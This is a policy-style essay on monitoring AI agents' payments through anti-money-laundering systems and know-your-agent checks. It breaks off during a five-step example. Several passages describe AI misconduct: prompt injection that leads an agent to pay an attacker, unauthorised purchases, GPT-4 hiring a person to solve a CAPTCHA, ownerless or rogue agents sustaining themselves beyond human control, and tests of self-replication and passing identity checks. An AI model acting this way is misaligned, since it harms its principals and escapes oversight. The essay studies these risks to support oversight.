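# Using Anti-Money-Laundering Systems to Monitor AI Agents That Transact on Their Own

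## How anti-money-laundering systems work and why they might be used on AI agents

Anti-money-laundering (AML) systems are the laws, checks and software that financial firms and public authorities use to look for criminal money. Under these laws, a bank or payment firm must verify its customers' identities, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions without a human approving each one, have recently begun to make payments. They order groceries, pay suppliers and buy online services, and much of that money passes through firms that already watch for crime. These firms might also be able to watch for agents that spend money without permission or for which no one is accountable.

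### Money laundering and the laws against it

*History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a chronology from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), defines money laundering as making illegally gained money appear legal. It typically has three steps. In placement, criminals bring the money into the financial system, for example by paying cash into a bank. In layering, they move it around, often through many accounts, until its path is hard to follow. In integration, they spend or invest it as though they had earned it honestly. The Council of the EU estimates that between 2% and 5% of world GDP, or €715 billion to €1.87 trillion, is laundered each year, though such a wide range shows that the estimate is very uncertain.

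Banks use a broader definition of laundering. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) explain in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that, from a bank's point of view, the international rules treat practically any dealing with criminal proceeds as laundering, whatever the customer intended and however simple the transaction. A drug dealer who pays the rent by bank transfer creates a laundering problem for the bank because the money came from crime.

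Those international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes AML recommendations and grades countries on how well they follow them. It was founded in 1989, initially to target the drug trade. The American system began earlier, with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash ones. According to Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering*, banks and the American Civil Liberties Union both challenged the Act in court. The banks objected to doing the state's work, and the ACLU objected on privacy grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the Act. Congress made laundering itself a crime in 1986, and the Treasury set up FinCEN in 1990. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses firms' reports. A 1992 statute added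 a duty to report suspicious transactions, and the Patriot Act of 2001 tightened customer identification and extended the system to terrorist financing.

### One suspicious payment, from customer check to police

Suppose a small furniture importer opens an account at an American bank. The bank first runs a "know your customer" (KYC) check to establish who runs the company, who owns it and what activity to expect. The owner tells the bank to expect card payments from customers, a few transfers a month to suppliers and very little cash. The bank uses the answers to build a risk profile, which may be just a rating of low, medium or high. This profile often determines how frequently the bank repeats the check.

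For four months the account behaves as the owner said it would. Then ten cash deposits of $3,000 arrive within fifteen days, and a wire of $29,000 goes out to a foreign company that the importer has never paid before. Transaction monitoring software compares payments with a set of rules, traditionally simple if-then statements. These payments match one of the rules, so the software raises an alert without a clerk having to notice them. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank regulators share for their examinations, describes a filter for almost exactly this pattern, cash transactions of around $3,000 that total about $30,000 over 15 days.

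An alert is weak evidence of money laundering, because inheritances, gifts and property sales can also look unlike an account's usual traffic. So a bank employee compares the deposits with what the owner told the bank, goes through the account's history and searches public sources. If the employee learns, for example, that the importer sold old stock for cash at a weekend market, they close the alert and write down why. If they find no good explanation, the case goes to a person or committee with the authority to decide whether to file a report. The FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment".

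The bank needs only a reason to suspect a crime to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. It does not have to prove a crime or identify which crime it might be, because investigation is law enforcement's job. If the bank decides to report, it has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. That period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, which may be well after the alert. The bank must not tell the importer about the report, and federal law protects the bank from being sued over it.

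Meanwhile, the wire has almost certainly gone through. A SAR gives investigators information but does not itself freeze any money, and the police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect account open. The report stays in FinCEN's database, where an investigator may start a case from it or find it two years later while looking into the foreign company. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, of more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies. Most respondents at each agency said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports to start or assist new investigations.

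Banks hear little about what happens to the reports they file. All American filers together submitted 3.6 million reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. Judge and Kashyap could not tell from the data whether the growth came from better detection or from firms filing defensively because they feared penalties. It is also unclear whether the effort has made laundering harder, according to *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025), which cites recent policy research.

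### Reports of cash and reports of suspicion

The importer's deposits also show why American law has two kinds of report. A bank must file the first, a currency transaction report, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in physical cash, even if nobody suspects anything. According to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), the US deposit insurer's examination manual, a bank must add up the cash that it knows one person has paid in or taken out at all its branches in one business day. It may exempt some customers who routinely handle cash, including government bodies, listed companies and certain established businesses.

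Deposits of $3,000 on separate days never reach that limit. Splitting cash in order to stay under it is an offence in its own right, which lawyers call structuring, but an automatic report cannot catch it. The SAR can, because it depends on judgement. For transactions of $5,000 or more in total, the bank must file if it suspects any of the following:

- the transaction may involve money laundering or other illegal activity;
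- someone designed it to evade the Bank Secrecy Act;
- it has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not something this customer would normally do, and the bank has looked at the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

The cash report is nearly irrelevant to AI agents, because software can't handle banknotes and card payments, wires and cryptocurrency transfers are not cash. Any use of AML on agents will have to rely mostly on the SAR and the monitoring that informs it.

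The dollar limits may soon rise. The $10,000 limit has not changed since 1970, so inflation has made it cover more and more transactions. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026), a House bill to update the thresholds for both reports, came out of committee in March 2026. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that senior Treasury officials might act on the limits, although a related rule proposal had left them unchanged. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reported that by September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking of higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer. Small banks have decent reasons to want higher limits, since they find the paperwork heavy, but the change would make small payments, the kind a shopping agent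 makes, even less visible.

### What it means for an agent to have spending power

An AI agent has spending power when it can cause money to move without anyone approving that particular payment, which a chatbot that only recommends a flight cannot do. Usually its principal, the person or company it acts for, has given it access to a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) gives the example of a business's procurement agent, which queries suppliers, compares their prices and issues purchase orders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites x402, a payment method from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for data and digital services over the web. They pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep their value equal to that of an ordinary currency.

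An agent may be able to spend more than it is allowed to. A principal can issue a mandate, a recorded and usually digitally signed statement of how much the agent may spend, on what and until when. If there is no mandate, or no software enforces it, the account balance may be the only limit on the agent's spending. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) warns that a single shopping errand could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

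An AI agent with the means to pay can make purchases its user hasn't authorized. When a *Washington Post* journalist was using OpenAI's agent Operator, it bought a dozen eggs for $31, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without first asking for confirmation.

A more distant possibility is an ownerless agent, which transacts with no identifiable person or organization directing it or answering for it. No bank would knowingly open an account for such an agent, but it could use a self-hosted cryptocurrency wallet, which requires only a secret key.

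*Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. "Orchestrate" can mean many things, so the figure is best read as a sign of what the payments industry is preparing for.

### Denton's proposal

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post by Peter Denton of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, argues for using anti-money-laundering systems on AI agents. It appeared on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, which carries a notice that posts give their authors' views and not necessarily those of the Bank or its policy committees, so publication there does not make the proposal central bank policy.

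Denton starts with computing power. Many proposals for regulating AI focus on the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. These chips are well suited to regulation because regulators can detect and count them, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and few companies make them. But controlling training doesn't control what people do with a finished model. Better prompts or tools can make the model far more capable without another expensive training run, an effect Denton calls "unhobbling", a term borrowed from Leopold Aschenbrenner.

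An agent could use money to hire people for work it cannot do, advertise to sway opinion, or rent computers on which to run copies of itself. Something like the first happened in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

Denton argues that payments have the same useful properties as chips. They are quantifiable because every payment has an amount, and concentrated because most pass through a small number of clearing banks, card networks and messaging systems. They are detectable because those firms keep records, and excludable because the firms can refuse service. A government that can instruct these firms can therefore give an agent access to money and later take it away. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling" and considers the reversibility a merit, because the authorities can relax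 the rules if fears about agents turn out to be overblown.

The idea that hubs confer power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how global networks concentrate around a few hubs. Whoever controls a hub can observe what flows through it (the "panopticon" effect) and cut users off from it (the "chokepoint" effect). Transaction monitoring and suspicious activity reports (SARs) use the first effect, and financial sanctions use the second.

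Denton lists five possible measures:

1. compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
2. stricter management of APIs, the interfaces through which one piece of software sends instructions to another, such as a payment service;
3. restrictions on what agent-controlled wallets may pay for, or caps on the volume or value of their payments;
4. systems that flag unusual activity by agents and escalate it;
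5. powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Together, these measures would create a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom over their money and agents operate under restrictions. Registration resembles KYC, and flagging amounts to transaction monitoring. Caps and emergency cut-offs go beyond what AML does today and are more like card limits and sanctions. Denton leaves open who should run the system. Central banks might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at stake, consumer regulators might keep the register, and industry bodies might write the API standards, or a new authority could do all of this.

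Denton calls withdrawing financial access a de facto "kill switch", arguing that AI systems without it cannot act at a meaningful scale. That holds for an agent that has to buy things, but an agent running on computers its principal already pays for can keep writing code and sending messages after the bank has blocked its card.

The comparison with chips is also weaker in one respect, because a payment may be easy to detect even when the agent behind it is not. When software uses a customer's stored card details, the bank may see the same thing it would see if the customer had typed them in, and all five measures depend on someone being able to tell the difference. Payment firms have since started working on ways to identify agents, under the name "know your agent" (KYA). Gordon reports that in September 2026 Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Digital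 Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" That month its sister company Ant International began work with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way of recognising trusted agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) describes products that the two card networks have released for managing the risks agents bring, and *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and others. The firms' motives are mostly commercial, to prevent fraud and reassure merchants and shoppers, but their work could supply the identification that Denton's measures lack.

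Judge and Kashyap's history also shows displacement, with money moving to wherever monitoring is weakest. When Congress tightened the rules for banks, launderers moved funds outside the banks. In 1994 Congress extended the banks' duties to money transmitters and similar businesses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. FinCEN confirmed in 2013 that the rules covered cryptocurrency, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years afterwards.

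Denton answers that enforcement need not be perfect, that most real economic activity still touches regulated finance, and that anyone who wants to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money must go through an exchange. For now, this describes procurement and wages fairly well. It applies less well to an agent that earns and spends stablecoins online, buying data and computing, because that agent may never need to convert them to ordinary money. Even then, the stablecoin's issuer is a possible chokepoint, as Denton also expects.

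### Lawful money, lawful goods, no permission

Even if every payment went through a supervised bank, AML systems could still miss an AI agent that acts without authority. These systems are designed to detect the proceeds of crime, and the agent may be spending lawful money on lawful goods.

No sensible rule in the process above would raise an alert for the $31 eggs. The bank knows its customer, the money is the customer's own, the payee sells groceries, and the sum is a tiny fraction of the $5,000 at which the SAR duty begins. A reviewer who saw an alert would be right to close it. The purchase was wrong only because the journalist had not agreed to it, which the payment record does not show. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, a problem PYMNTS also reports from a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, an American bank-owned payments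 company.

An agent with no owner is a harder and more worrying case. For example, an agent could sell translations online and use the income to rent the servers it runs on, long after the person who started it has lost interest. Its income is legitimate and server rental is an ordinary purchase, so it has nothing to disguise and no need for placement or layering. Repeated checks on the source of its money would find nothing suspicious.

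Anti-money-laundering systems have been used for a poorly matched task before. Terrorists can pay for an attack out of wages, so after 2001 banks had to start looking for legally obtained money that was intended for crime. Judge and Kashyap call this "a very different type of aim" from finding illicit gains, even though both need information about flows of funds. The precedent suggests that legislators can use the same systems for a new purpose. But Congress had also made financing terrorism a crime, so banks had a specific offence to look for. The FFIEC's grounds for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) include no equivalent for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

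The reporting ground closest to covering an agent's unauthorised spending applies to payments that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of keeping with the customer. It does not require the money to be the proceeds of crime, so it could in principle catch an agent whose spending departs from its principal's habits. It would work best on large and unusual payments. It would miss an agent that buys ordinary things in modest amounts. It would also miss one that has bought the same things since the account opened, because its unauthorised spending would be the customer's normal pattern.

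AML does cover some misuse of agents, such as a launderer using one to move criminal money between accounts. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, discusses agents that fraudsters trick into paying them. In these cases the money becomes criminal proceeds only when the fraudster receives it, so the usual AML checks apply to the receiving account.

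In the remaining cases, the question is whether the agent has authority to make the payment. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on the same day in November 2026, financial officials on opposite sides of the world asked how an institution can determine whether an agent acting for a customer is entitled to move the customer's money. The origin of the funds and the type of goods would not show this, so the bank would need to know who gave the agent permission and how far that permission went, or find some sign in the payments themselves of whether the agent was acting within its authority.

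## Choosing what to watch for and where agents meet regulated money

Before a bank can write a rule about AI agents, it has to decide which agents it is worried about and why. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent payments, sorts agents by how autonomous they are. The least autonomous only give financial advice. Supervised agents make preapproved types of payment and ask a person about exceptions. Delegated agents make a wide range of payments within set limits, and people check on them periodically. Fully autonomous agents receive only broad goals and constraints. Monitoring matters most for delegated and fully autonomous agents because their payments can go wrong before anyone reviews them.

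### Four kinds of trouble

The most familiar case is a person who uses an agent to commit a financial crime. A fraudster might have an agent sell tickets to a concert that does not exist, collect the takings in several accounts and pass the money on. Existing AML law covers this fully, because the money is the proceeds of fraud and the agent is only the fraudster's tool. Banks also already look for the patterns these payments leave, such as money that arrives from many strangers and leaves within hours.

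Responsibility is less clear when nobody asked for a crime. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. A court might struggle to decide who committed the fraud, but a bank needs only a suspicion to file a report.

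An agent can also exceed its mandate without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a small firm lets its procurement agent spend $500 a month on printer paper, and the agent finds a bulk discount and buys a year's supply. AML law does not cover this. It is a dispute between the firm, the seller and perhaps the company that provided the agent. The bank sees a larger than usual payment to a regular supplier, just as it would for a sensible bulk purchase. Unless the bank can check the payment against the mandate, it will probably learn of the problem only when the firm asks for its money back.

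Outsiders can hijack an agent even if its principal set it up properly. Language models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Mao and colleagues describe how it can lead to an unauthorised transfer. For example, an agent booking a hotel might read a planted review that tells it to send a "deposit" to the attacker.

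AML law covers part of this, since the usual checks apply to the account that receives the deposit. The attacker's bank also has better evidence than the victim's bank, because it can see one account collecting deposits from unrelated people, while the victim's bank sees only a payment to a new recipient. But a hijacker could have the agent buy computing time from an honest company for the hijacker's own use. No criminal's account would receive money, and the payment would look like one of the agent's normal purchases.

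No AML offence covers an ownerless agent such as the translation seller that pays for its own servers. The law applies to it only where a firm has to identify its customer, and the customer on file may be the person who lost interest long ago. The agent's account might pay for servers and software but never for rent, food or wages, but the same is true of many small online businesses. Denton asks at what point delegation becomes an abdication of autonomy. Payment data cannot show this, because a satisfied owner who leaves the account alone produces the same payments as an absent one.

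A $40 payment for server time could belong to any of these cases. It might pay to host a fraudster's fake ticket shop, exceed what the principal wanted to spend, serve a hijacker or keep an ownerless agent running.

### Who can see and stop a payment

How much a firm can learn depends on how the agent pays. There are four main routes.

| Route | Who sees the payment | What data they get | Whether they can stop it |
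|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant and the merchant's bank | Card number or a substitute for it, merchant, type of business, amount and time. The banks usually do not see the items | Yes. The issuing bank can decline it in seconds, and the customer can dispute it later |
| Bank account reached through a software interface (API) | The customer's bank, the payee's bank and any company whose app sends the instruction | Account holder, payee, amount and reference. The customer's bank also sees which app or access key sent the instruction | Yes. The bank can refuse the payment or cut off the app |
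| Stablecoins held with a company | The company, and anyone who reads the blockchain if the payment leaves the company's own books | The company has the customer's identity and history. Everyone else sees wallet addresses, amounts and times | Yes. The company can refuse to send the coins, and many issuers can freeze them |
| Self-hosted wallet | The seller, anyone who reads the blockchain and any company that relays the payment | Wallet addresses, amounts and times, but no name | Partly. A relaying company can refuse, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins. Bitcoin has no issuer that could |

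Unlike a stored card, the API route lets the bank tell that software sent the instruction. This does not show that the software was an AI agent, because ordinary payroll programs use the same kind of interface.

A company that holds stablecoins for its customers knows who they are, but outsiders may not be able to tell the customers apart. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that wallet companies commonly fund many customers' agents from one central pool of funds. On the blockchain, this looks much like one person running hundreds of wallets. An investigator would have to ask the company which customer was behind a payment.

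The self-hosted route involves very little supervision. x402, the payment method from Coinbase, shows how it works. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs, describes the steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a piece of data.
2. The website replies with a price.
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed permission to take that sum from its wallet.
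4. A company called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

No person approves any step in the sequence, so a control that relies on human review, such as a confirmation screen, cannot work. The facilitator resembles a payment company but has less power, since facilitators never hold the money or control the wallet's keys, according to Galaxy, a digital asset firm.

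Even so, the largest facilitator could be a useful chokepoint. Ling and colleagues found that it relayed 64% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where most of them take place. This supports Denton's prediction that hubs will form even in decentralised networks. But the hub is easy to avoid, because an agent it refused could try another of the 30 facilitators that Ling and colleagues identified.

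Price affects which route an agent takes. In research it funded and carried out with the data company Artemis, Visa separates shopping on a person's behalf from small payments between programs. Cards suit shopping, where the payments look like ordinary online purchases, but their fixed fees make them a poor fit for tiny payments. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock in which 76% of agent payments were below 30 cents, roughly the minimum fee on a card payment.

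So the agents most likely to make a purchase their owners don't want are mostly on cards, where banks have good controls but cannot see the mandate. An ownerless agent would more likely use a self-hosted wallet, where controls are weakest. These routes are also starting to mix. OpenZeppelin describes AgentCard, a product launched in June 2026, which pays in stablecoins if the merchant accepts them and by card otherwise, so a bank monitoring the card would see only some of the agent's purchases.

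### Do cryptocurrency users still need an exchange?

Denton answers the problem of self-hosted wallets by arguing that their users still need regulated exchanges to get ordinary money. Launderers are a fairly favourable test of this claim, since most of them want money they can spend on houses and cars. Jiang (2026), in *Crypto Money Laundering*, cites estimates from Chainalysis, another company that traces blockchain payments, that about 60% of laundered cryptocurrency went to centralised exchanges and 13% to decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending services that run as programs on a blockchain.

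Exchanges are well worth watching because sixty percent of the money reaches them, but that does not mean everyone has to use one. Some of the remaining money may reach an exchange later, which would support Denton's case. However, a centralised exchange is not necessarily well regulated.

Jiang mainly criticises AML law for assuming there will be an intermediary to regulate, when cryptocurrency's creators wanted to do without intermediaries. In practice, few projects have managed this. Jiang thinks that arguably only Bitcoin comes close to full decentralisation, and that many supposedly decentralised services still have identifiable people developing, governing or operating them. Regulators may therefore have more people they can put pressure on than the industry suggests.

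Marino and Juels are much more worried. They argue that cryptocurrency gives agents dangerous abilities that a bank account would not. With no bank in the middle, nobody may be able to halt or reverse a payment, and wallet addresses do not carry names. Agents could also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. An agent could publish one that pays whoever completes a job. People might accept because the program guarantees payment, without knowing that software had hired them. The contract could keep attracting people after someone shut the agent down.

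They accept that exchanges and companies that hold customers' coins can exert some control. But an agent could learn to use exchanges with lax identity checks, to pay for real goods in stablecoins, or to send its money through a mixer, a service that obscures where coins came from.

Marino and Juels go too far when they write that nobody can freeze a blockchain account. They later acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can block addresses and freeze or confiscate coins. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value of x402 payments was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, so Circle could in principle freeze the money of almost any agent that pays this way. But it would need to know which wallets to freeze and act before the agent swapped its USDC for something like bitcoin.

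Marino and Juels propose finding those wallets by extending the fraud-detection tools that companies like Chainalysis already sell. The tools would look for patterns typical of agents and for unauthorised or harmful payments, including those made by a rogue AI (one that has escaped human control). Marino and Juels also suggest that stablecoin issuers could require proof that a human approved an unusual transfer, for example through a biometric check in a phone app.

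The proposal makes most sense when a case starts with a theft or scam, because investigators can follow the stolen money. But a rogue AI might never steal anything. Marino and Juels themselves describe one that builds up funds through routine trading and is hard to notice among other traders. Looking for automated behaviour would not narrow the search much, since people already use ordinary programs to trade and pay.

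### Buying computing power without ordinary money

Some agents already buy computing power with stablecoins alone. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports Chainalysis research finding that developers who use x402 put USDC in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it on computing power, current web data and tools for working on code. Once the wallet is funded, none of these purchases has to involve any bank the agent may have.

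The seller probably does need ordinary money. A company that rents out computers has to pay its staff and its electricity bill, so it will eventually take its stablecoins to an exchange. Denton's chokepoint therefore still exists, but it is one step further from the agent. The exchange checks the computing company's identity and sees it converting its sales revenue into ordinary money, which is normal for a business. If investigators already suspected a particular wallet, they could trace its payments to the company and ask the company for its records on the customer, but the exchange would be little help in finding a suspicious wallet in the first place.

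The computing company is then best placed to ask who its customer is, but AML law generally does not require it to, because renting out computers is not a financial service. A government that wanted to control ownerless agents might achieve more by requiring identity checks for large purchases of computing power than by adding checks at exchanges.

Jiang proposes a digital identity system in which small cryptocurrency payments can stay pseudonymous but larger ones require a verified identity. This is a reasonable compromise for people, who may want privacy for cheap purchases, but the system would miss most agents unless it also counted their total spending. More than 87% of the payments in the Chainalysis data were for less than 10 cents, and an agent paying 10 cents at a time would need 50,000 payments to spend $5,000.

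Outside the banking system, labour is harder to buy than computing power, because most workers want wages they can spend in ordinary shops. This limits what an agent could do without banks but would not necessarily stop it from running, because an agent can go a long time without hiring anybody.

### How much money agents are moving

Published estimates of agent payments range from a few thousand dollars a month to billions, mostly because analysts count different things. Nearly all the figures come from x402, whose payments anyone can look up on a blockchain. They leave out agents that use cards and bank accounts, so they are a poor measure of the total.

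The largest numbers come from the broadest definitions. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026. Its data include exchange deposits and transfers between blockchains, because those can use the same technical method as an agent buying data. One blockchain, Arbitrum, had 90% of the dollars but only 1.9% of the payments, which would be unexpected if agents were making millions of tiny purchases.

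Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Its head of research told Grigera Naón that the growth was likely to be exponential. But *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported that x402 volume had fallen 93% in 2026. Both figures can be right because Chainalysis's is a running total, which cannot fall even if volume does.

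A lot of the early activity was also fake or circular. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They included a payment if it left a particular mark in USDC's records and a known facilitator had relayed it. They then traced money into and out of the wallets to see whether the payer and the recipient were linked.

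They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. These payments made up 54% of the dollar value. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets. Some of those might be real business, such as a company moving money between its customers' agents, but they are not evidence of independent buyers and sellers. Only 15% of payments went to someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

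In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Such payments are cheap to make because facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Public rankings list services by number of transactions, so operators have a reason to inflate their numbers. When the main facilitator began charging for each payment in January 2026, volume dropped sharply, although some of the biggest operators were winding down around the same time.

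Ling and colleagues estimate that genuinely independent payments were worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only money shown to have reached an advertised service from a payer with no identified link to it. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove was fictitious. Reporting such a wide range is more honest than giving a single number.

Hodge is the only one of these analysts to estimate how much of the spending came from AI. Hodge starts with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing payments to self, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million. Hodge then applies two tests for AI spending. The looser one counts any wallet whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also requires that the pattern last for months and that the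 wallet either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened total passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about 16 months. Hodge puts recent agent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. These could be underestimates, because an agent that buys the same thing from the same seller every day would fail both tests. This problem can't be reliably fixed, because an agent and an ordinary script can produce identical payments.

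| Analyst | Period | What the analyst counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026 | All payments using a similar technical method, on several blockchains | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion |
| Grigera Naón, from Chainalysis | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | Cumulative x402 payments on Base | More than 138 million payments |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | x402 payments on Base through known facilitators | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million, of which at most $20.3 million is independent |
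| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments, excluding identified fake and test activity | 109.6 million payments, $15.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | x402 payments on three blockchains, after screening | $25.6 million, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looks like AI agents |

The share of x402 transactions that Artemis's filter classifies as artificial has changed quickly. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that it averaged 64% between November 2025 and February 2026 and peaked at 90% on one day. A separate Four Pillars report says the share had fallen to the 20% range. Artemis does not publish its full method because operators could use it to avoid detection, so outsiders cannot check whether artificial transactions became rarer or just harder to detect.

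Newer payment methods are smaller still. According to Visa, the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handled about $25,000 in the first few weeks after its March 2026 launch.

The totals are small, so the money involved does not make monitoring agents on these blockchains urgent. This is also a good time to experiment, before there is much to disrupt. But a detection system trained on raw x402 data would mostly learn to recognise scripts and people paying themselves.

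### Can agents get money on their own?

In the Chainalysis data, about 90% of the active agent wallets studied received another deposit within 30 days, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign that developers are topping them up for continuing work. New wallets also start spending much sooner. In late 2025 the median wallet made its first purchase 73 days after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 the gap was only 18 minutes.

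Most wallets selling services through x402 have earned very little. Ling and colleagues looked at Coinbase's public catalogue of services for agents and found 811 distinct wallets behind the listings on Base. Of these, 624 had received at least one payment, and their median lifetime income was $3.96. Only 249 had earned $10 or more. An ownerless agent that depended on this market would probably soon run out of money for its servers.

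Marino and Juels describe an AI agent called Terminal of Truths, which had a wallet containing a token called $GOAT. The agent began promoting the token, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. This shows that an agent can raise money by attracting attention, but people had given this agent the wallet and told it about the token, so it did not acquire the funds unprompted. Marino and Juels think an agent without such access might learn to use cryptocurrency with freely available software, though they don't report having observed this.

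Safety researchers have tested some of the necessary skills. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether models could copy themselves and keep the copies running without human help. This includes obtaining money and computing power. In 2025, AISI tested five leading models and found that they could set up rented cloud computers but struggled to pass KYC checks.

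AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but had more trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, a summary of AISI's findings, says that models had also become better at passing identity checks.

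AISI ran these tests in simplified, controlled environments, so they do not show that a model could open an account at a real bank. The tests are also more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The progress on identity checks is the most relevant result for banks. Cards, bank accounts and stablecoins held with a company normally require a firm to check who the customer is, so an agent that could pass as a person would get past the main barrier to all three.

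## Tying an agent to a responsible person

An AI agent might apply for a bank account, pass the online checks and run the account for years, but the bank's customer would still be a person or a company. This is because AI agents are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*), so a bank cannot sue one over an unpaid overdraft and a court cannot fine one.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, consider two ways to assign responsibility for what an agent does. The agent could be liable itself, which would require the law to treat it as a person, or it could count as the tool of a particular person or organisation. They think only the second is workable at present, because the law of agency already attributes an agent's acts to its principal. But courts developed that law for human agents such as brokers, so it is uncertain how they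 will apply it to software.

It can be harder to tell whether the customer authorised a particular payment. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, says that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognised agent. Clicking "pay" gives that instruction, but it is less obvious that telling an AI agent in March to keep the office stocked with paper is an instruction to buy 40 reams in October.

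Company accounts also make it harder to tie an agent to a responsible person. When a company opens an account, the bank asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US law on company ownership defines these as individuals who control at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it, according to GAO's *Status of Treasury's Safeguards for Providing Access to Information on Corporate Ownership* (2026). An agent might make every decision at a company, and the ownership form would still name only individuals, such as a founder who had not looked at the account for a year.

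### One laptop, five steps

Payment firms use "know your agent" (KYA) for a range of products, but a complete check would have five steps. In an example adapted from Lin and colleagues, Maria, who runs a design studio, wants her agent to buy a laptop for no more than $1,200 by the end of the month.

1. Verify the principal. Maria's bank checks her passport, or relies on the check it made when she opened her account.
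2. Bind the agent to her. The agent has a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one that lets others check the signatures. Maria logs in to her bank and registers the public key as belonging to her agent.
3. Record the mandate. Maria signs a statement that this agent may buy one laptop, for up to $1,200, from any of four named shops, until the 31st.
4. Check the mandate at payment. The agent picks a laptop for $1,140 and sends the bank a signed order with the mandate attached. The bank's software checks the signatures, the shop, the price and the date, and whether the agent has already used the mandate. It would refuse a $1,350 laptop.
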